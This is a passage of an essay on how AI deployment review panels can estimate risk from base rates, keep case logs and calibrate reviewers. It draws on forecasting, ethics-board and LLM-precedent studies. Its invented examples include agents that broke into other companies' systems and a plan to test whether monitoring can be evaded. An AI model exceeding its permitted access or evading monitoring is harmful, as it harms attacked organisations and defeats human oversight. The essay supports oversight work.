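Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects every account of probability that can usefully guide decisions, although philosophers have often treated it as a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency. He thought part of the problem disappears once we accept that a probability is always relative to some condition, which means that a release has no single risk. Reviewers still have to choose which condition to use. A review body should therefore never record a figure such as 5% without naming the reference class behind it.

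### The outside view

Reviewers may not look for a base rate at all. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Such decision makers take the *inside view*, forecasting from the details of the plan, rather than the *outside view*, which means asking how similar efforts turned out.

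Kahneman's favourite example was a team he belonged to that was developing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. When asked about similar teams he had known, one member, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the expert's second answer was surely a fluke. He claimed only that the outside view, with a properly chosen class of cases, shows roughly where the answer lies and sometimes shows that the inside view is far off.

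The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how a forecaster picks a class of past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution. The class must be broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new project. For British roads, he used 172 completed projects. In 80% of them, costs overran by no more than 32%, so a planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should add 32% to the estimate.

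Britain made the method mandatory for major public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 transport projects approved after that date with an earlier review of 50 large public projects. The average overrun was 38% in the earlier review and 5% in the later projects. Park also looked at 68 American transport projects that didn't use the method. Their budgets were supposed to be sufficient 70% of the time but were sufficient only 53% of the time, whereas the British budgets were sufficient 62% of the time against a target of 50%.

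These results are encouraging, but the comparison is rough. The earlier review covered a different mix of projects, and Park's sample left out any that were cancelled. Some of the fall in overruns also comes from raising the budgets. A road that costs £138 million is 38% over a budget of £100 million, but only 20% over if planners have already raised the budget to £115 million. The higher budgets served their purpose of being more realistic, but they don't show that anyone built roads more cheaply. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, tested forecasting accuracy more directly and found that the method was more accurate than the most common traditional techniques for both cost and time on real projects.

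Reference class forecasting needs many finished projects, outcomes measured in the same units, and someone with the authority to require its use. A review body for high-stakes AI deployments has perhaps six cases, compared with Flyvbjerg's 172. He thought the outside view helps most with projects that are new to an organisation but familiar elsewhere. He also warned that a reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that past cases may not predict outcomes more extreme than any of them. Both warnings apply to a model at a new capability level.

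When the promoter of an Edinburgh tram line allowed 25% for unexpected costs, a reviewer calculated that an 80% chance of staying within budget required 57%, and found little justification for the lower figure. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) gives the general principle that an estimate based on a project's details should either match the outside view, which is based on the results of similar projects, or come with robust, clear evidence for the difference. A review body could apply the same rule to a product team that believes its agent is safer than the rest of its class.

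The team may also have a reason to pick a flattering class. Flyvbjerg distinguished honest optimism from deliberate misrepresentation, and expected the method to do little about misrepresentation unless independent reviewers checked the forecasts. According to Park, Kahneman thought the method could reduce both, but he also wanted an independent check. The review body should choose the class itself, or at least ask the team which others it considered. Otherwise the team in the example could report six clean releases and never mention the hacking agents.

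### What six clean releases can show

The company has had no incidents in six releases, but this observed rate of 0% doesn't show that the seventh release is free of risk. Several standard methods give a more sensible estimate.

One is to ask how high the true rate could be without making six clean releases very surprising. If each release independently has a probability *p* of an incident, the chance of six clean ones is (1 − *p*)⁶. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

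*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

This is the 95% upper bound. At any higher rate, a run of six clean releases would happen less than 5% of the time.

Another is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary incident and one imaginary clean release to the record. With *x* incidents in *n* releases, the estimate is (*x* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which here is 1/8, or 12.5%. A Jeffreys prior, a common starting assumption in Bayesian statistics, adds half of each instead. The estimate is then (*x* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1), which here is 0.5/7, or about 7%.

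| Clean releases | 95% upper bound | Rule of succession | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

With 300 releases, all three figures are close to zero. With six, the choice of method can change the decision. If the company refused any release with more than a 10% risk, this one would pass under the Jeffreys estimate and fail under the other two figures. The review body should therefore choose its method before it sees the record, so that it can't pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

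Much of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. The rule of succession gives an average over all the rates that could have produced the record, while the upper bound is deliberately pessimistic. The rule's assumptions also imply an upper bound of about 35%, close to the 39% from the other method. Reviewers should agree on whether they want a best estimate or a cautious limit before they argue about priors.

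These figures hold only if the releases were independent, had the same underlying incident rate, and any incident would have been noticed. If only half of all incidents are noticed, the upper bound doubles to 79%. If all six agents relied on the same misuse filter, their releases were partly a single test of that filter. Researchers who assess safety-critical software have studied both small records and related tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only what the evidence supports and then draws the most cautious conclusion consistent with it. The evidence can include how similar software behaved in the past.

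A count of releases also leaves out how widely and how long each agent was used. An agent that ten customers used for a week counts the same as one that a million customers used for a year, though the second had far more opportunities to cause harm.

### Borrowing from a broader class

Before any releases, the rule of succession and the Jeffreys prior both put the risk at 50%. That is a strange starting point for an event such as an attack on a power grid, and a broader class of cases can provide a better one.

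In the example, four agents had strong hacking ability and one of them caused an incident, which gives a rate of 25%. Among all 80 agents the rate was 5%. Reviewers can combine the two by *partial pooling*, which treats the broad rate as if it were a certain number of extra cases. If the narrow class has *x* incidents in *n* cases, the broad rate is *b*, and reviewers count it as *m* cases' worth of evidence, the estimate is

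(*x* + *m* × *b*) / (*n* + *m*)

With *m* at 10, this is (1 + 10 × 0.05) / (4 + 10) = 1.5/14, or 10.7%. If *m* were 2, the estimate would be 18.3%, and if it were 50, it would be 6.5%. A high value of *m* means that reviewers think hacking agents are much like other agents. When there are many narrow classes, statisticians can estimate *m* from how much the rates vary among them. A review body with one or two such classes has to use judgment, so *m* is another number to fix in advance. (The four hacking agents are also among the 80. Removing them so that they don't count twice leaves 3 incidents in 76 cases and lowers the estimate slightly, to 10.0%.)

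The broad class has more cases, which makes its estimate less noisy than the narrow class's, but those cases are less like the new one, which biases the estimate. The next table shows each estimate's typical error (root mean squared error), assuming that the true rate in the broad class is 5% and that the classes don't overlap.

| True rate for hacking agents | Four narrow cases | 80 broad cases | Pooled, with *m* = 10 |
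|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 points | 5.6 points | 5.8 points |
| 25% | 22 points | 20 points | 16 points |

Four cases are so few that the broad class gives a slightly better estimate than they do, even when its true rate is only a fifth of the right one. Pooling does almost no harm when the broad class fits fairly well, and it helps when the fit is poor. None of the estimates in the second row is good, though, and a panel may trust a figure like 10.7% too much. It would be fairer to describe it as "roughly one in ten, and possibly several times that."

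### Weighing past cases by similarity

A reference class treats a case as either in or out. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler offered an alternative that allows degrees. In their theory, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) set out in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, a person judges each possible act by how well it worked in past cases, and gives more weight to the cases that most resemble the present one. In symbols, the value of act *a* in problem *p* is

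*U*(*a*) = Σ *s*(*p*, *q*) × *u*(*r*)

The sum runs over the past problems *q* in which someone chose act *a*. For each one, *r* is the result, *u*(*r*) is how good or bad it was, and *s*(*p*, *q*) is how similar the old problem is to the new problem *p*. The person chooses the act with the highest total.

Two reviewers on the company's panel might remember the same three cases and agree on how each turned out.

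| Past case | Decision | Value of the result | Similarity, reviewer A | Similarity, reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant for vetted customers | Approve | +4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Public agent that broke into another company's systems | Approve | −10 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Hacking model held back for more testing | Refuse | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Reviewer A thinks who will use a deployment matters most. For A, approving is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 and refusing is worth 0.5, so A approves. Reviewer B thinks what the system can do matters most. For B, approving is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 10 = −5.8, so B refuses. More facts about the three cases might not bring them closer to agreement. They need to discuss whether vetting customers matters more than limiting what the agent can do, and they are more likely to notice the need if each writes down similarity weights before the meeting.

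Because the theory adds results instead of averaging them, many easy successes can outweigh one close match. If the panel had also approved ten routine chatbots, each worth +4 and each with a similarity of 0.2 to the new agent, they would add 8 to the value of approving. Reviewer B would then approve too, although nothing about the hacking agent had changed. A panel could prevent this by averaging the results or by ignoring cases below some minimum similarity.

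The original theory also treats every approval as the same act, which doesn't suit a body that attaches different conditions each time. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) extends the theory so that the past results of one act can count when evaluating a similar one. The results of an approval with strict monitoring could then inform a decision about approving with looser monitoring. A review body would probably be wise not to let the formula decide, since the values and similarities are matters of judgment. The formula is more useful for finding out why two people disagree.

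### When the new model is more capable

All of these methods assume that the new case is comparable to the old ones, which may not be true of a more capable model. If the company's six earlier agents couldn't have broken into a bank even without safeguards, their clean record is little evidence about whether the safeguards would stop an agent that can. Better statistics won't fix this. The 39% upper bound applies only to further releases like the first six, and the risk from the new agent could exceed it.

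Researchers on self-driving cars face a related problem each time the software changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on how safe driving before a change can support a claim of safety after it. Their argument depends on assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption may be reasonable for an AI update that only repairs a faulty filter, but it is much less reasonable for a new model, because the same advance that helps defenders find security flaws also helps attackers find them.

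The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* relies on a comparison of this kind. A developer can avoid an independent outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied. This is in effect a reference class of one, compared on benchmark results and features such as architecture. Two models with similar scores can behave differently when given internet access, so a reviewer should ask whether the benchmarks covered the ways the new model could cause harm.

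Comparing each model only with the last one also lets risk build up, just as a series of approvals can. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that this could happen unnoticed across the industry, because developers measure added risk against different, shifting baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects especially to judging each open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, against the developer's previous one. A company can't recall downloaded copies the way it can withdraw a model it hosts itself.

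### Classes built on how things fail

One response to the objection is to ask how often a particular mechanism fails, rather than how often earlier models caused harm. Companies have been misconfiguring test environments, losing passwords and missing alerts since long before AI agents existed. If the new agent could escape only through a badly configured network, the reviewers could ask how often the company's networks are badly configured. That rate doesn't depend on how clever the agent is, although its chance of finding and using a mistake does.

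In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a risk into a chain of events and first estimate how much harm would occur with little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how much a model with given test results would change each part of the chain. For cyberattacks, the parts are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

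In an example with invented figures, 20 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, for 100 attempts a year. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of spreading through the network, and then a 50% chance of being paid, 5% of attempts succeed. If each successful attack causes $2 million in damage, the yearly damage is $10 million. A model that doubled the chance of getting in would raise the damage to $20 million.

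The baseline in this calculation could come from records of ordinary crime, so the new model doesn't have to resemble earlier ones. The estimate of the model's effect still rests on expert opinion, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to test the estimates against. They argue that numbers still make mistakes easier to find. If an estimate predicts ten times the usual damage, for example, and the yearly totals don't change, someone can go back and find the error. The approach is weakest where a model makes possible an attack that no human group has ever attempted, because the calculation then has no baseline.

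Base rates can also show how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes weighting a model's failure rate on each type of harmful request by how common such requests are. A model that wrongly complies with 2% of requests for sexual content and 2% of requests for violent content looks equally safe on both. But if 1 in 100 user requests is for sexual content and 1 in 1,000 is for violent content, a million requests would produce 200 failures involving sexual content and 20 involving violent content. This weighting works for harms that accumulate over many users, but it would be a poor guide to the risk of a biological attack, for which a single request could be enough.

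Developers have published little of this sort about their own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of the twelve developers it reviewed published probability or severity scores for the risks they identified, and only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios.

### Several base rates, or none

When no class is clearly right, reviewers can report several side by side. The panel in the example would record 0 in 6, 1 in 50, 4 in 80 and 1 in 4, with a sentence on how each class resembles and differs from the new agent. Sometimes the choice of class doesn't affect the decision. If the company would accept no more than a 1% risk, none of the four records is good enough to support approval. If it would accept 10%, the vetted releases and the 80 agents point towards approval and the hacking agents point against it, so the panel knows which comparison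 it has to debate.

In other cases the panel should record "no defensible base rate", either because no earlier system could have failed in the way that worries the reviewers or because nobody would have noticed if one had. The panel would then have to rely on direct tests of the model and its safeguards. But people tend to think their own case is unique, as Kahneman and Lovallo observed, and a team could use this entry to avoid an unwelcome statistic. A panel that makes this entry should therefore list the reference classes it considered and explain why it rejected each one.

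A company without comparable cases can sometimes create some by releasing a model in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a version of this for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping. Each stage exposes the public to limited risk, and safe operation supports a somewhat stronger claim about the next stage. An AI company could begin with a hundred vetted customers and then expand access. The first stage would give it good evidence about accidents, which can happen to any customer, but much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, because vetting is supposed to exclude the people most likely to attempt it.

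## What should a case log record, and does it help?

Reviewers can compare a new deployment with earlier ones only if someone recorded the earlier ones in enough detail, and ordinary minutes often lack that detail. UMBC's *IRB Meeting Documentation* (2025), the procedure of the research ethics board at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, requires minutes to give the basis for changing or disapproving a study, summarise disputed issues and count the votes. This leaves the gap Coleman criticised, because the board can approve an undisputed study without recording why. A later panel that wanted to know the reason would have to ask someone who attended the meeting.

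### What an entry needs

A case log entry should let a stranger reconstruct the decision. The one below is invented.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Release an agent that finds security flaws to 40 hospital security teams. Decided 3 March. |
| Facts known that day | The agent broke into 6 of 20 test networks without help and refused 94% of disallowed requests. The company monitors use as it happens. Nobody had tested the agent with internet access. |
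| Criteria applied | Deployment policy, version 3.1. The panel treated the hacking threshold as reached because the tests could not rule it out. |
| Outcome and conditions | Approved for six months. (1) No internet access. (2) No other customers. (3) Staff review a random 10% of sessions. |
| Reasons | Vetting and live monitoring outweighed the agent's hacking ability, and the hospitals had no comparable tool. |
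| Dissent | Before discussion, three members would have approved and two refused. The final vote was 4 to 1. The dissenter wanted outsiders to try to evade the monitoring first. |
| What would have changed the decision | Evidence that the monitoring misses more than 1 in 20 staged attacks |
| Later results (added 10 September) | One customer shared a login with a contractor, and the company cut off access that day. Staff found no attacks in the sessions they reviewed. |

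If a panel decides a case on 3 March, the facts in its log entry have to be the ones it had that day. If someone later rewrites the entry to include a weakness that came to light in June, the next panel will think the first one knowingly accepted it. Corrections should go in separately, with their own date.

An entry also needs to say what was absent or untested. An entry that left out three of the eight yes-or-no factors in the earlier example could describe any of 2³ = 8 different cases. Small details can also matter. In *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* (2022), Andrew Hedrick, who analyses research proposals for Ohio State University's ethics boards, describes an online survey that asks hospital patients only for their age, gender, ethnicity and number of children. A board might call the answers anonymous, but adding a ZIP code could make many of the patients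 identifiable. A log that described both versions of the survey as "collects demographic data" would not distinguish them.

A case log should record the version number of the criteria to help later reviewers work out whether two outcomes differ because the rules changed or because the judgment did. It should number each condition separately so that a later panel can see exactly which ones it is keeping. It should also list conditions apart from requests to fix a document's wording, which can otherwise distract from the safety requirements.

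Asking what would have changed the decision can expose disagreement that isn't visible in the vote. Two members might both approve the hospital agent, one because she trusts the monitoring and the other because he trusts the hospitals. They would probably disagree about offering it to a less trustworthy customer, and the review body benefits from knowing that before such a request arrives.

The dissent field should include what members thought before the discussion. When reviewers' written checklists differ from the board's conclusion after discussion, UMBC records the conclusion in the minutes. That is reasonable for an official record of the decision, but a log should keep both. If 60% of qualified reviewers would approve the hospital agent, as the first judgments suggest, a different panel of five voting without discussion would refuse it about 32% of the time. If 80% would approve, as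 the final vote suggests, such a panel would refuse it only 6% of the time. Five people are too few to estimate either percentage precisely, but a log that kept only the final vote would make the case look much more settled than it was.

A log entry that reports "found no attacks" should also give the share of sessions checked. If five sessions had involved an attack, a random 10% sample would have missed all of them about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Even a complete record of harm would not show whether the panel decided well. As Rosenfeld pointed out about ethics boards, it would be very difficult or impossible to find a comparison group that faced the same risks without any review. A careless approval can also turn out well by luck, which is a good reason to record results separately from the original reasons.

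### Refusals, withdrawals and near misses

A log that contains only approved deployments will mislead the people who use it. Suppose a review body has received 20 proposals to give an agent internet access. It approved eight and refused four, and the product teams withdrew the other eight after reviewers asked difficult questions. A team that searched a log of approvals would see an approval rate of 100%. Including the refusals would lower the rate to 67%, and including the withdrawals as well would lower it to 40%.

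The log should include withdrawn proposals, which are easy to leave out because the body never decided on them. A team that withdraws a proposal after hearing the panel's concerns has often, in effect, been refused. It may also return with a narrower description of the same system, which new panel members will not recognise unless the log contains the first version. The entry should record what the reviewers had asked and whether the team answered.

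The log should also include proposals that never reach the panel, such as those a Microsoft Responsible AI Champ settles by relying on a past case.

Near misses are events that would have caused harm if one more thing had gone wrong, like the shared login in the invented entry. They are useful because incidents are rare. A company with six releases might have no incidents but three near misses, each of which had roughly a one-in-ten chance of becoming an incident. The expected number of incidents would then be 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, or about 5% per release, whereas the incident count alone gives 0%. The one-in-ten figure would be a guess, but reviewers could at least argue about it. Staff will stop reporting near misses if each report counts against their team, so whoever keeps the log should probably not also judge the team's performance.

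### What happened when ethics boards tried it

According to Hedrick, ethics boards usually learn from a researcher's complaint that they have treated similar studies differently. Sometimes the board can then explain that the studies weren't really alike. A searchable log would let the board check for inconsistencies before anyone complained, and several institutions have tried to build one.

*Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* (Bean, Henry and colleagues, 2010) described a "decision bank" at Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre, a Toronto hospital. The bank stored the ethics board's decisions under themes such as consent, study design and privacy. The hospital hoped it would make decisions faster, more consistent and easier to account for, but the bank was still too new to show whether it would.

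The ethics office at Seattle Children's Research Institute keeps a simpler record, a searchable document of short notes on questions that the regulations leave open, such as how to handle studies that record conversations. The staff member who raised the question writes the note, which gives the background, the decision and an example. The notes take little work to maintain and help new staff, although they need regular checking. This format suits recurring questions better than it would suit a dispute over an entire deployment, where the combination of factors matters.

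Software had given boards easy access to documents, but not to their own earlier reasoning. In *Managing What You Can't Measure*, Stephen Rosenfeld (2020) presented visual tools he had developed for his own reviewing to address this problem. One shows past studies of the same treatment in one panel and past studies of the same illness in another. Each study appears as a disk that opens its full review record. Another tool places every review of a single study on a timeline and marks the ones that took longer than expected, since a long discussion is likely to be worth reading. An AI review body could use similar displays for the models and tools it has reviewed. Rosenfeld thought that sorting studies by features such as treatment, illness and level of risk would take relatively little effort, but he did not report testing whether the displays changed anyone's decisions.

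A year later he co-wrote a paper on a pilot project that ran into more trouble than expected. *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent* (Seykora, Coleman and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to summarise the past decisions of American ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs), so that later reviewers could use them as precedent. The team worked at the University of Pennsylvania, within the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO), and began with comparative effectiveness research, which tests existing treatments against one another.

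The team tried several ways of writing the summaries and judged whether the results were efficient to produce, valid, searchable and comprehensive. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a co-author, said in *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* that no method met all four criteria. The team concluded that boards need support to write summaries during the review itself, which should make the summaries quicker to produce and more accurate.

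The criteria could conflict, since a comprehensive summary takes longer to write and a short one may omit the fact that a later reviewer looks for. Writing the summary during the review helps because the people who know the reasons are still present and can correct any that are misstated. Someone working from old minutes can only guess at what the board left out.

Writing time is much less of an obstacle for grave AI cases than for routine ones. At half an hour per entry, a company with 450 submissions a year would spend 225 hours on its log, while a body with two grave cases a year could spend a full day on each entry.

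AEREO's *Current Projects* (2026) lists the follow-up, a "decision summary bank", as in progress in autumn 2026, including research into what helps or hinders it at individual sites. AEREO's *Publications and Completed Projects* includes the 2021 pilot but no later study of the bank. AEREO promotes the system as a way to make decisions more consistent and efficient, but nobody appears to have published data on whether any such log makes ethics boards more consistent.

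Joel Seah, who is involved in the follow-up, prefers the term "decision summary" to "precedent" because it doesn't suggest that boards must follow the old decision. In SPIRIT's *Chat-IRB*, an interview about using language models in ethics review, he recommended regular audits for entries that reflect bias. If an institution keeps a biased entry for the historical record, it should flag it for human readers and any AI system that uses the log. An AI review body could likewise mark an approval that it has since overruled, so that nobody mistakes it for current practice.

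Seah also described a language model that would prompt a board to reconsider or justify a decision that departs from past ones. *Development of application-specific large language models to facilitate research ethics review* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposed models built for ethics review and called for pilot studies. Before relying on such a tool, a review body would need to know how reading past cases affects the model.

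### How past cases move a language model's decisions

In October 2026, Yao, Yang and colleagues tested this on refund and claim requests (*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, 2026). They gave models a written policy, a request and three similar past cases, then changed either the facts of the past cases or their recorded outcomes while keeping the request the same.

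The main test used paraphrases of nine public policies, including Best Buy's rules on returns and the US tax agency's rules on waiving penalties. One author wrote 310 requests meant to be close calls. The researchers kept the 65 that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one, two or three of four attempts.

For each request, the author also wrote six near-copies with a few details changed. Under the policy, three of them deserved approval and three deserved denial. DeepSeek saw one set of three at a time, with every outcome recorded as "approve", every outcome recorded as "deny", or no outcomes at all. It decided each request six times under each arrangement, which gave these approval rates:

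| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Facts supported approval | Facts supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 38.5 points in the first column and 44.9 in the second, an average of 41.7. In one case, a customer of the game store Steam wanted a refund after an update removed a feature that the store had advertised. The customer had played for three hours, and the policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play. DeepSeek refused the refund all six times when the three past cases were marked "deny" and approved it all six times when the same cases were marked "approve".

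The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With no outcomes shown, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. For example, a request with three hours of play may look weak next to three cases with less than two hours. The model might be reasonably inferring what the request lacks, or strong past cases might raise its standards. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

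Yao and colleagues checked whether the model was just correcting its own mistakes. Three people judged 40 of the requests using only the policies and agreed on an answer for each. The drop was 24.6 points for requests they would approve and 23.3 points for those they would deny, so the comparison also pushed DeepSeek away from answers the three people considered right.

Accurate records did not solve the problem either. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of requests when it saw no past cases. Seeing correctly recorded cases lowered that rate, to 44.1% when the cases were approvals and 28.7% when they were denials. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed an effect of 32.7 points for outcomes and 21.0 points for facts on the same requests.

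Recorded outcomes mattered much less when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Changing the outcomes then moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 9.0 points (95% interval 0.0 to 16.5), compared with 42.7 points in the same run when the cases were near-copies of the request itself. The facts of the past cases still had an effect of 22.3 points. A log of high-stakes AI deployments will seldom contain a near-copy of a new proposal. If a model reading such a log behaved like DeepSeek, the facts of the old cases could influence it more than their outcomes, and in the opposite direction from the one the designers probably intended.

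### Re-deciding stored cases

A log may also contain wrong decisions. Yao and colleagues had a model decide each stored case again from its facts, then showed the new decision in place of the recorded one. They tested this on invented policies and deliberately reversed some of the stored outcomes.

When a quarter of the outcomes were reversed at random, they hoped the check would cut the resulting shift in new decisions by at least 70%. Four versions of the check cut it by an estimated 31% to 50%, and none of these reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. Part of the problem was that the checking models made mistakes, which the measure also counted.

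A further, unplanned analysis measured only movement towards the reversed outcomes. By that measure, the check removed most of the damage. Hiding the outcomes worked about as well when the errors were random, but less well when they were concentrated in the cases that the search ranked highest. Re-deciding old cases may therefore be worth trying, if someone also tests it on a log without planted errors, where it can introduce new errors.

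### When past cases beat rules

Past cases looked considerably more helpful in an earlier study, *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023). In it, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether comments should stay up, and 60 other people, from two demographic groups, rated how toxic social media posts were. Some worked from written guidelines. Others saw 15 similar past cases and marked the ones that applied, and the outcomes of those cases determined the decision.

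In four of the five groups, people's decisions matched the group's known judgments more often with past cases than with guidelines, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. Language models following a similar procedure gained 20.8 to 32.9 points in the same four groups. In the fifth group, an online community with unusually permissive moderation, neither people nor models improved by a statistically clear margin.

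Chen and Zhang also recorded what people decided when they had read the past cases but were free to depart from them. In the four groups that had improved when precedents were binding, these decisions were not detectably better than decisions based on guidelines. In the fifth group, there was a clear improvement only when people were free to depart from the precedents. Giving reviewers a log to read may therefore achieve little unless the body also decides how much weight past cases carry.

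The two studies are compatible. Chen and Zhang counted a decision as accurate if it matched the group's own judgments and treated past decisions as reliable, which favours a method that follows them. Yao and colleagues altered the record and found that models followed it even when it was wrong.

Neither study concerns deployment review. A refund desk or a Reddit community has many past cases, and its mistakes do limited harm. Chen and Zhang found results unpredictable when people or models had only one or three past cases to draw on, and an AI review body may have about that many grave decisions. Yao and colleagues did not test people, who might be more or less easily swayed than DeepSeek. Reviewers would still be prudent to read the facts of an old case and write down how they would decide it before they see the outcome.

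### What a log costs

A detailed log can create legal risk. Rosenfeld observed that the minutes of ethics boards often contain only what the regulations require, presumably because the boards worry about liability. An AI company has similar reasons to write little. If the hospital agent in the invented entry later helped someone attack a hospital, the victims' lawyers would want to read the dissenter's warning about the monitoring.

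The details that help a later panel understand an approval can also help someone challenge it in court. A company could respond by having its lawyers remove most of the detail from each entry, but then the next panel would learn almost nothing from the log. It would do better to keep entries short and factual and let dissenters write their own sentence, though some legal risk will remain.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem for AI than for most medical research because a log entry may describe how to get past a safeguard still in use. *Ethics Outside the Box* lists several ways for ethics boards to share decisions safely, including removing sensitive information, as the bioethicist Robert Klitzman suggested, or waiting until a study is over. It also mentions publishing only successful applications, but warns that this may undermine transparency. Publishing only successful applications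 would hide the refusals that a later reviewer most needs for comparison.

If a company deletes the agent's test results and the description of how the monitoring works from the log, an outside reader can no longer judge whether a new case is similar. The company could keep a full log for the few people who review grave cases and a shorter one for product teams, with a note wherever it omits something that affected the decision.

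If companies shared their case logs, each review body would have more cases to draw on. Seah has suggested something similar for ethics boards, a national database of anonymised summaries from many institutions, which could show whether one board is unusually cautious. Frontier developers would find it harder to stay anonymous, because so few companies build the most capable models that a model's description could identify its maker.

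## Can reviewers practise on cases that have not happened?

A body with only two grave cases in its log can invent more for a calibration exercise. Calibration can mean bringing reviewers' standards together, so that they mean the same thing when they call a risk serious. It can also mean making their probabilities match reality, so that the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. A panel can achieve one without the other. Five reviewers who all put the chance of an incident at 1% agree with each other, but their estimates are far too low if one release in ten leads to an incident.

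### Working through an invented case

An organiser makes several copies of a base case and changes one fact in each. The base case could be the hospital agent from the invented log entry. That agent had live monitoring and no internet access. One copy gives the agent internet access. In another, staff review its sessions the next day instead of live. In a third, the company has already announced a launch date. The launch date doesn't affect how dangerous the agent is, so this copy tests whether reviewers respond to something they should ignore.

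With eight yes-or-no factors, this design needs nine cases, whereas covering every combination would take 256. It can't show how factors interact, though. For example, internet access might matter much more when monitoring is slow, so the organiser should add a few cases that change two factors at once.

Reviewers then work alone. For each case they score the risk from 1 to 10, give their main reason and list anything they would want to know that the file leaves out. The organiser should mix the copies with unrelated cases, because anyone who sees them side by side will spot the changed fact. Five reviewers might return these scores:

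| Case | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Internet access | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Next-day monitoring | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Launch date announced | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Reviewer B scores every case two points above D, but both respond to each change in the same way. C ignores internet access, which adds three points to everyone else's scores, and reacts much more strongly than the others to slow monitoring. E thinks the agent is safer once the company has announced a launch date. If the body refused anything above 5, only C would approve the agent with internet access.

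The group then discusses the reasons. C may have misread the file, in which case the organiser should write it more clearly. C may believe that live monitoring would stop an attack in time, which the company could test. Or C may accept the extra danger because hospitals need the tool, which is a policy question for leadership to settle. The organiser might do better to raise the launch date with E in private.

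After the discussion, the body revises its criteria, perhaps by requiring staged attacks on the monitoring before any agent gets internet access. It then has to test the new wording on fresh cases, since reviewers who see the hospital agent again may only remember what the group decided. The fresh cases should look different but depend on the same factors, such as an agent that orders parts for a power company. The body should write all the cases at the start and choose at random which ones reviewers see first. Otherwise, an easier second set could make the new criteria look better than they are.

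A small exercise can't prove much. Suppose two reviewers disagreed on 8 of 20 cases before the discussion and 4 of 20 afterwards. If the discussion had no effect, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

### What rater training achieves

Companies use something similar, called frame-of-reference training, for people who rate employees or job candidates. A trainer explains each quality that trainees will rate and describes what weak and strong performance look like. Trainees rate a candidate in a practice video and compare their ratings on a whiteboard. The trainer then explains what score the candidate should have received and why. A session can take about 45 minutes.

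Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review of the experiments found that the training improved rating accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies and confirmed that the training improves accuracy, though more on some measures than on others. Early averages based on few studies often shrink as evidence accumulates, so a review body should probably expect a gain smaller than 0.83 standard deviations.

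"Accuracy" in these experiments usually means closeness to scores set by experts. For example, three experienced assessors might score a video separately and then agree on the correct score. This works for job interviews because assessors have seen many of them. Nobody has comparable experience of a model at a new capability level, so the training might only teach reviewers to agree with whoever set the target scores.

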